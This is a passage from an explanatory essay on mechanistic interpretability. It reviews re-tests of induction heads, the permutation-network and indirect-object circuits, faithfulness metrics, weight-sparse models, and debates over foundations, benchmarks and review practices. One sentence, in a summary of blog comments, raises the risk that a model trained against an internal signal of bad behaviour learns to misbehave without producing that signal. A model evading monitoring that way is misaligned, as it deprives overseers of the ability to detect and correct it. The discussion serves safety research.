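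Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the top 5–10% for induction as well, so removing many induction heads will probably damage the function-vector mechanism too.

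To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm, and the difference grew with model size.

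The 2022 measurements weren't necessarily wrong. On a score like the one Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads still did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models grew. The disagreement came largely from two meanings of "in-context learning". Most researchers mean learning a task from a few examples, while Olsson and colleagues measured the general benefit of having more text. They distinguished the two meanings and explained their choice, but later studies often treated the two as the same.

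The two mechanisms also appear to be related. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

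Re-tests in 2026 fit this revised account. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour in three models. The model grown by adding layers during training and the model that reuses its layers both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined, with scores of 0.87–0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the single strongest head clearly reduced copying in three models, but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did as much damage or more.

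Removing one head is a weak test if other heads can do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) sorted each model's heads into groups using its weights, without using activations, and removed the whole group in which induction heads were concentrated. This affected copying in six models, including GPT-2 small. Because the groups were found without activations, the result is some of the better evidence that the finding about induction heads does not depend on one method.

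### Networks that combine permutations

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. Doing two permutations in a row has the same effect as a single permutation, so a table showing the result for every pair has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Researchers train a small network on part of this table and have it predict the rest. Two teams gave different explanations of how the network does this, even though the mathematics of the task is completely known.

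*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) based its explanation on *representations*. In mathematics, a representation assigns a table of numbers, called a matrix, to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network turns its inputs *x* and *y* into matrices *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*), multiplies them, and scores every possible answer *z* by

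score(*z*) = trace of *ρ*(*x*)*ρ*(*y*)*ρ*(*z*⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *z*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *z*. With the simplest matrices for five objects, the trace counts how many objects end up where they started. Only the right answer undoes *x* and *y* completely, so it scores 5, and every wrong answer scores 3 or less.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and reported completely reverse engineering the networks. Its explanation used cosets, which are sets of permutations with something in common, such as moving object 2 to position 4. A typical neuron outputs almost nothing when the combined permutation belongs to its coset, and otherwise raises the scores of the answers outside that coset. With enough neurons for different cosets, the right answer gets the highest score.

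Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Every network they examined showed both patterns, but neither team had explained precisely how the neurons worked together. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, the matrices shuffled a small fixed set of vectors, and each ordered pair of vectors had at least one neuron. The most common set had five vectors, which requires at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

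This also explained a result that Chughtai's team had left open. Their networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs a set of ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons. Explaining this result is a good sign by Lakatos's standard, although the pattern was already known.

Causal interventions had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where that explanation could not be correct, the results again seemed to support it. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

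A *compact proof* was more informative. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without trying every input. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that do this in three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how strongly it prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could differ from it.

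For example, if the idealised network gives the right answer a 5-point lead and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and calculated the minimum accuracy that each of two explanations could guarantee. The coset explanation guaranteed a minimum of 0% for every network, while their own guaranteed 50.4% on average. Calculating the guarantee from their explanation took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from Wu and colleagues' explanation, for instance by leaving out some pairs of vectors.

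An explanation with a guarantee of 0% may still be correct. The rival team wrote the coset program and admits that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Compact proofs also require knowing the right answer to every input, which researchers rarely know for a language model. Still, the explanation proposed by the check's own inventors failed it for nearly half the networks.

These two explanations turned out to be incomplete descriptions of one mechanism, unlike the conflicting algorithms that fitted the XOR network. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that both had passed peer review, and that it took a third study to show how they fitted together. The test case is still in use. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) adopts Stander's task and training set-up and adds three harder ways of combining permutations.

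### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

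The team worked backwards from the output. At each stage, they replaced the information travelling from one attention head to a later part of the model with information from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and saw which replacements damaged the answer. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads, which does three main things:

- *Duplicate-token heads* detect that "John" has appeared before.
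- *S-inhibition heads* direct the attention of later heads away from "John", the subject.
- *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some heads in the circuit were unexpected. Backup heads copied the name only when Wang and colleagues disabled the usual name movers, and negative heads made the right answer less likely. The circuit also included induction heads, which helped detect the repeated name instead of continuing a sequence. The circuit failed Wang and colleagues' hardest tests. It also left out the MLP blocks, although the model could not do the task without them.

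Researchers often judge such circuits by a faithfulness score. They disable everything outside the circuit and calculate

faithfulness = 100 × (lead of the right name with only the circuit working) / (lead in the full model)

The lead is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. In the full model it averaged 3.56, so a circuit that produced a lead of 2.85 on its own would be 80% faithful.

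*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that this number depends heavily on how the activations outside the circuit are disabled. Wang and colleagues replaced each one with its average over sentences with three different names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the replacements would still have carried the information that one name was repeated, and the circuit would not have had to detect it. Setting the activations to zero would have removed even the information about the grammar that all the sentences share. The circuit has to compute something different under each method, so the same 26 heads can get different scores.

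Miller and colleagues list six such choices, including whether to disable whole heads or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same set of choices. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by disabling whole heads. Two other well-known circuits were similarly sensitive to these choices. Faithfulness scores from different papers therefore can't show whether newer circuits are better than older ones, unless the researchers disabled the rest of the model in the same way.

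None of this overturned the three steps, and researchers still use the circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the task partly because its findings could be compared with the known circuit, and used sparse features to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The circuit may now be too well known for testing AI research agents, which could appear to discover it when they had only read about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the main types of head from memory but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

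### Gao's case that circuits are getting better

In December 2025 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that circuits were becoming simpler and more faithful. He started from the indirect-object circuit, whose 26 heads each contain 64 channels, more than 1,600 in total. His team could now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

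In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the models to make their circuits easier to interpret. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

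For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the team searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced each activation outside it with that activation's average. They averaged over all the training data, which is a harder test than averaging over similar sentences because the replacements carry less information about the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

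One circuit with only nine connections closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Roughly, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the most impressive result in the study because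 the explanation predicted an error nobody had been looking for, even in models the team had not made sparse.

The comparison with the indirect-object circuit is less straightforward because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while Gao and colleagues built new ones that would be easier to explain. Gao's team interpreted three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and the team doubts that they will ever match the most capable models. Gao expects that the techniques can be extended to existing models but has only preliminary results so far. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparse models are easier to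 understand, but also shows how much of the advantage comes from the models themselves.

Every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can think of, Gao wrote, so they have to use weaker ones. He sees progress as gradually moving to stricter tests. But a more rigorous circuit may look no more impressive than an older one, which gives researchers little reason to do the extra work. Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

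This admission fits both readings of the turnover. Researchers who know their tests are too easy have a goal, which is more than the most pessimistic reading allows. But a test on which every method scores zero cannot help them choose between methods. For now, they have to choose using the weaker tests, and Miller and colleagues showed how much those tests can vary.

The main objection in the comments on Gao's post was that full understanding is impossible because an AI system absorbs too much detail from the world for any person to hold in mind. The commenter added that even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change that answer. Gao could settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods, but the commenter doubted that this would differ from Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach. The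 commenter also thought that self-repair and negative heads made even this modest goal difficult. Both had appeared in the indirect-object circuit, where backup heads could hide the effect of removing a component. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue.

Another commenter defended ambitious work by arguing that simpler safety methods eventually stop working. If developers use a signal inside a model to detect bad behaviour and then train against that signal, the model may learn to behave badly without producing it. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause instead. This commenter would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years, which is much longer than most interpretability methods have been tried.

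A mathematician raised a different possibility, that researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none that covers all of it. The weight-sparse circuits give some reason to take this seriously, because Gao and colleagues found that only some components had the same meaning throughout the training data.

### Which parts lasted

Each of the older findings combined a phenomenon, a mechanism and a claim about how much the mechanism explained. These parts have fared differently.

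| Finding | Phenomenon | Mechanism | Claimed importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Later studies found the heads in many models | The copying rule still stands | Weaker: other heads matter more when large models learn a task from examples |
| Combining permutations | Both patterns in the neurons were real | Each explanation was incomplete, and the combined one fits about half the networks | Neither explanation was complete |
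| Indirect-object circuit | The model reliably prefers the right name | The three main steps still stand, but the circuit leaves out the MLP blocks | Uncertain: the faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable the other parts |

The claims that held up best were about something specific, such as which token a head attends to. Claims about how much a mechanism explained were weaker, and depended on measures that researchers had not agreed on. Results can therefore accumulate without a settled theory, but it is harder to know how much they explain together.

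These cases only partly test whether findings survive a change of method. Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads much as Olsson and colleagues had, so their main advance was a better control and a second measure. The permutation networks had the most independent check, but they are also the least like a real language model.

The three findings are also unusual because they have been checked. Miller and colleagues call the indirect-object circuit the most studied circuit in any language model, and researchers are more likely to return to a famous result than an obscure one. Lan and colleagues complain that replications and negative results often don't fit into a paper, so they end up in forum posts, private messages and chat servers, where other researchers may never find them. Nobody has counted how many of the field's circuits and features have been independently re-tested, and three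 well-known cases can't show how many of the rest would pass.

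## Whether foundations must come before methods

Researchers can re-test old findings without changing how they develop new methods. Some want a larger change, and argue that the field should work out what an explanation is, and how to judge one, before putting much more effort into new ways of producing explanations.

### The argument for foundations first

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent case for putting foundations before methods. Their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, covers *explainable AI*, a broad field that includes mechanistic interpretability as well as saliency maps and similar methods. They argue that researchers in this field developed methods before deciding what the methods were for or what would count as success, so their results are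 hard to compare and do not build on one another.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want more work on four things: definitions of what an explanation is, the properties it should have (such as faithfulness), ways to evaluate it, and ways for people to act on it. *Counterfactual explanations* show what a clear definition offers. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change a model's decision. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the explanation might be that it would have accepted the same applicant with £2,000 more income. Formally, the task is to

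find the *x*′ closest to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) is the desired decision

where *x* is the original application and *f* is the model. Anyone can check whether a proposed *x*′ changes the decision, and two methods can compete to find the smaller change. SAE researchers have no equivalent. They have to choose how sparse an SAE should be, but nobody has said formally what this choice means for the explanation that comes out.

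A precise definition is not enough. If the smallest change is to the applicant's age, the explanation would be faithful to the model but useless to the applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore think researchers need to work on definitions and applications together. They do not want a pause in work on methods, and they say researchers can start with any of the four problems.

### A survey of 617 papers

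To see where the field's effort goes, Moshkovitz and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, but their results also include a conference from 2025.

| What the paper claims to contain | Share of papers |
|---|---|
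| A new method, as the main contribution | 77% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The papers showed little sign of change between 2023 and 2024, though one year is too short to establish a trend. The share proposing a new method rose from 75% to 80% at NeurIPS and stayed at about 75% at ICML. The share with a formal definition stayed at 7% at NeurIPS and fell from 16% to 10% at ICML.

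Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If Gemini got 12% of its answers wrong at random, about 12% of papers would appear to contain a formal definition even if none did, and the true share of papers proposing a new method would be about 86%, rather than the reported 77%. Random mistakes would therefore make the imbalance between new methods and formal definitions look smaller than it is, though systematic ones, such as overlooking definitions in appendices, could exaggerate it.

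The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods for explaining models that already exist, but only about a quarter of the papers were primarily about such methods. Half were about models designed to be interpretable, and 19% were primarily about mechanistic interpretability. The percentages in the table combine all these papers, so they may not hold for mechanistic interpretability alone.

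It is also hard to tell whether 77% is high without the same count for another branch of machine learning. A "new method" could be a small improvement to an SAE or a completely different approach, so the survey measures how many methods researchers propose but not how often one replaces another.

### What users of these methods reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had tried to explain a model. When asked why they had chosen their method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented and 47% said it was popular. Only 29% said that rigorous research supported it. (People could give more than one answer.)

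To judge whether the explanations were correct, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, 35% used a quantitative measure and 12% ran a user study. Another 24% did not check, and most of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, which is a poor test for a tool meant to reveal something new.

Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, so at least seven people gave both answers. The methods may have helped these people, but the questionnaire can't confirm it. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

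The questionnaire has little to do with mechanistic interpretability in particular. Only four respondents had used mechanistic methods, while twenty-four had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that their criticism is not mainly about research on model internals done for scientific understanding. This would exempt the studies of networks that combine permutations, but not a tool presented as a way to help developers detect harmful requests. Much of the work on SAEs falls in between, because researchers hoped it would make models safer but judged it largely by reconstruction error.

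In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the project, Srinivas (2026) describes some of these problems as "growing pains of a nascent field". This is close to the optimistic reading of method turnover, although Srinivas thinks the remedy is to work on foundations. He hopes the field will find its own version of ImageNet, the image classification challenge that computer vision researchers used to measure their progress. ImageNet required photographs that people had labelled, but no theory of vision. A similar shared test would be a much more modest foundation than a formal definition of explanation.

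### The argument for letting methods lead

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that many current methods are broken, so a foundation built on them could be wasted. For instance, a detailed theory of what each neuron represents would have lost much of its value when researchers stopped treating neurons as the basic units. It may be better to discard bad methods quickly and try others.

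Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want goals and tests that future methods could also use, not theorems about existing methods. This works well for a test such as whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour, because the test doesn't depend on what the explanation is made of. It works less well for a definition of "feature" or for causal abstraction, because both have to assume something about how networks represent information.

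Another objection is that quick, informal work can help people now, while foundational work may take years to produce anything usable. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that good foundations would reduce the effort wasted on dead ends. Neither side can easily show that its approach is faster overall, since that would require knowing how long the foundations will take.

The third objection is that theory often follows practice. Machine learning researchers argued publicly about this in December 2017, after Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won an award for an influential older paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked but that they understood poorly.

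In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them. Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before anyone had a theory of how they flew. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

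LeCun also thought that demanding theory first could do damage. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because they could not prove that training would reach a good solution, even though it often did in practice. They worked instead on methods with better guarantees, which LeCun compared to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. Interpretability researchers could make a similar mistake if they studied only networks small enough for compact proofs.

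LeCun's examples are all inventions that worked, so they cannot show how often practice without theory fails. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post on the exchange, suggests that LeCun argued partly against points Rahimi had not made. Rahimi's later proposals support this. *Google AI Expert*, a news article, reports that Rahimi and several colleagues recommended removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked, and running basic sanity tests on its results. Researchers can do both without a theory of why the algorithm works.

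Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), another response to the speech, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's theoretical work and the Diffie–Hellman key exchange method to alchemy. Unlike a failed steam engine, a broken cipher can go unnoticed because its output looks just as scrambled to its user as a secure cipher's. German forces kept using the Enigma machine in the Second World War while the Allies read many of their messages. Practice can safely come before theory when failures are obvious, but a wrong explanation of a neural network may look as convincing as a correct one.

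Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly contrast explainability with deep learning, where researchers could see their models improving without a theory because predictions became more accurate on shared benchmarks. Explainability researchers have no such signal, so Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more new methods to add to the confusion rather than resolve it.

This is a strong reply to LeCun's argument, but it applies to some goals more than others. Testing SAEs on detecting harmful requests gave a clear signal, which helped persuade a leading team to give them lower priority. Researchers have no such signal to tell them whether they have correctly described how a network works. For that goal, the thermometer is a better comparison than deep learning, because the thermometer's developers had no correct temperatures to check their readings against.

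### How thermometers improved without a correct standard

In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature. According to Mapping Ignorance's article about the book, *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), they first had to decide what could serve as a fixed point and how to compare different thermometers.

People first judged temperature by touch. They could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice, so they could check that an instrument at least moved in the right direction. Early instruments, called *thermoscopes*, showed whether something was getting warmer or colder but had no numbers. Once people trusted a thermoscope, they could use it to correct their sense of touch. For example, if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels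 cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives the same reading next to each hand.

The next problem was to put numbers on the scale. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* quote Edmond Halley's 1693 complaint that every workman used his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Instrument makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. Robert Boyle suggested the freezing of aniseed oil, and Halley suggested the air in a deep pit.

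Freezing and boiling water eventually became the usual fixed points. A thermoscope could provide a rough check, because it returned to about the same mark whenever someone put it in freezing water. More careful work showed that the boiling point varied with air pressure and the vessel, and that water could get hotter than its normal boiling point without boiling. Scientists kept boiling water as a fixed point and improved it by specifying the pressure and measuring the steam instead of the water.

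Two fixed points still do not determine the temperatures between them. The obvious approach is to divide the distance between them evenly:

temperature = 100 × (*h* − *h*₀) / (*h*₁₀₀ − *h*₀)

Here *h* is the height of the liquid in the tube, and *h*₀ and *h*₁₀₀ are its heights at the two fixed points. This formula assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Liquids expand differently, so thermometers that agreed at both fixed points disagreed in between. The NYU notes give these readings in degrees Celsius:

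| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chang describes choosing between thermometers as a circular problem. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so scientists infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of the liquid in a thermometer. This requires a rule that connects the two, but to test the rule, they would already need to know the temperature.

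Some experimenters tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of water at 0° and 100°, which they expected to give a mixture at 50°. But that expectation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which they could not check without a thermometer they trusted.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He assumed that an object could have only one temperature at a time, so he checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers differed by at most about 0.3°C, even when the air inside them had different densities. Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent, but as Mapping Ignorance points out, this did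 not prove that they were right.

Scientists could also compare instruments that worked in different ways. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer cannot do reliably. He used a thermocouple, which measures temperature through the electric current produced at a junction of two metals. He had compared it with an air thermometer, and it gave a freezing point of −40.5°C. According to the NYU notes, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this. The instruments relied on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to share an error.

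The general definition of temperature came last. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. He and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records.

Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him about it, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

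### What could serve as fixed points in interpretability

Temperature is a validated basic concept today, but scientists used thermometers long before they had a general definition of it. This counts against the idea that interpretability researchers must define what a feature is before they can make progress, but it does not show that new instruments are enough. Halley's contemporaries had plenty of thermometers but could not compare readings from different ones until they agreed on fixed points.

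Researchers did not need a definition of a feature to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes or with randomly initialised dictionaries, so the field could have required these comparisons from the start.

Comparing SAEs trained from different random starts is already a close equivalent of Regnault's test. SAEs do badly on it, since two runs can share fewer than half of their directions. But consistency can't be the only test, because two thermometers stuck at 20° will always agree, even when both are wrong. Researchers also need fixed points, meaning cases where they know roughly what a method should find.

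A network with random weights could serve as a zero point because it has learned nothing. Automatic interpretability scores fail this test because they are similar for trained and random networks, like a thermometer that gives similar readings in ice and steam. A random network still responds to patterns in its input text, so researchers may have to refine this zero point, as scientists refined the boiling point. For example, they could measure how much more a method finds in a trained network than in a random one.

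Researchers can also build a mechanism into a network or plant features in artificial data, so that they know the right answer. These tests can separate methods that look equally good on other measures, as the artificial data did for SAEs. But success on a simple artificial case may not carry over to a large language model. Regnault's mercury thermometers, likewise, could agree at the usual fixed points and still diverge at higher temperatures.

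Induction heads are the closest thing interpretability has to a naturally occurring reference point for testing new methods. Researchers have found them in many models and with more than one method, so a new tool for studying attention heads should probably find them too. But a single mechanism provides only a limited check, and the size of its effect depends on the measure and on whether researchers remove one head or a whole group.

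The comparison has a more serious weakness. Regnault could reject inconsistent thermometers because he assumed that each object had a single temperature. A network may have several equally good explanations, as the XOR experiments and the work on parameter decomposition suggest. If so, two methods could disagree without either being wrong, and strictly requiring agreement could eliminate good methods. An explanation also has many parts, unlike a temperature, so two methods may agree about only some of them.

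### Benchmarks and evaluation frameworks

Several groups are now trying to provide shared tests. One such test is MIB, a 2025 benchmark that Barez and colleagues discuss in their survey. It has standard tasks for judging circuits and causal variables (internal quantities, such as features, that affect what the model does). For circuits, it combines faithfulness scores from different tasks and settings to measure how well each method finds the parts of the model that matter.

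Common settings make faithfulness scores comparable, which they were not across the circuit papers that Miller and colleagues examined. This improvement is partly a matter of convention, like agreeing to divide every thermometer's tube evenly. A high score on MIB would not show that a circuit is the only good explanation. Among benchmarks with narrower questions, RAVEL tests whether a method can locate the features for a given concept, and SAEBench combines reconstruction measures with practical tasks such as removing gender bias.

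Barez and colleagues also propose a framework for judging any method in five ways.

| Dimension | What researchers ask | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of changing each part? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
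| Stability | Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | Overlap between runs with different random starts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance without them, and with only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions about the model |

Two of the causal measures show why a single score can mislead. If *M* is the model's performance on a behaviour, then

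necessity = 1 − *M*(parts removed) / *M*(normal)

sufficiency = *M*(only these parts working) / *M*(normal)

Suppose a model normally scores 4 on a task. It scores 3.6 when researchers remove a group of attention heads, and 3.2 when only those heads are working. The heads have a necessity of 0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.8. This could happen if backup heads take over when the usual ones are missing, as in the indirect-object circuit. Researchers would conclude that the heads are much less important if they measured only necessity than if they measured only sufficiency.

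The framework requires researchers to compare a method with baselines such as random directions, single neurons and probes, and to report any failures and the results on all five dimensions. This would make it harder to publish only the flattering results. But the framework does not settle what to do when the dimensions conflict. Parameter decomposition, for instance, seems more faithful than transcoders but gives less consistent results than transcoders trained in the usual way, so researchers could apply the framework correctly and still disagree about which method is better.

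Barez and colleagues present the framework as a starting point. They accept that other measures may suit some studies better, that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. A field may therefore need a minimum standard that takes few resources to apply, as well as a complete one.

### Judging methods by scientific standards

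In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could use interpretability to evaluate AI models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is *falsifiable* if some test could show it to be wrong. It is *reproducible* if researchers consistently find the same mechanism across runs and on somewhat different inputs. It is *predictive* if researchers can use it to correctly predict what the model will do in new conditions.

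They illustrate the need for predictions with a translation model. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor" even when the English sentence does not give one. Suppose a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to men, which might not. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, but they predict different responses to a female doctor or a man with another job. Only examples unlike the training data can show which explanation is right.

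Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards. One is the concept bottleneck model, a network that must identify concepts chosen by experts and then base its answer on them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

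None of the four methods meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and a "maybe" means a careful study might meet a standard that its method often fails. The table also leaves out circuits, transcoders and parameter decomposition. Still, probing, one of the oldest methods, rates at least as well as SAEs on every standard, which counts against the assumption that newer methods are more scientific.

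### Reviewing claims after publication

A benchmark tests methods, but a field also needs to track which claims have held up. In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed *continuous reviewing* as a way to do this. Researchers would use a shared platform to post replications, negative results and criticisms that do not fit into a paper. The community would turn useful checks into guidelines, such as running a method on a random baseline and confirming that its results get worse. The system would also record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim.

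This last part could help answer Meehl's question about which results survive when a method falls out of favour. If a study showed that one kind of activation patching was unreliable, researchers could look up the claims that depended on it instead of distrusting every circuit or none. It would also encourage them to state the assumptions that Lin and Liu found missing from well-known papers.

Lan and colleagues do not think the field should have started with such rules. They think flexibility is healthy in a new field while nobody knows what good practice looks like, but that interpretability researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, so that researchers do not lock in a mistaken assumption or treat a completed checklist as proof of quality. One example they follow is a biology standard for the minimum information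 to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

The difficulty is getting people to take part. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be much less useful without an active community. Checking someone else's result takes time that could go to a new method, and conferences would have to give credit for such checks before many researchers could make them a priority.
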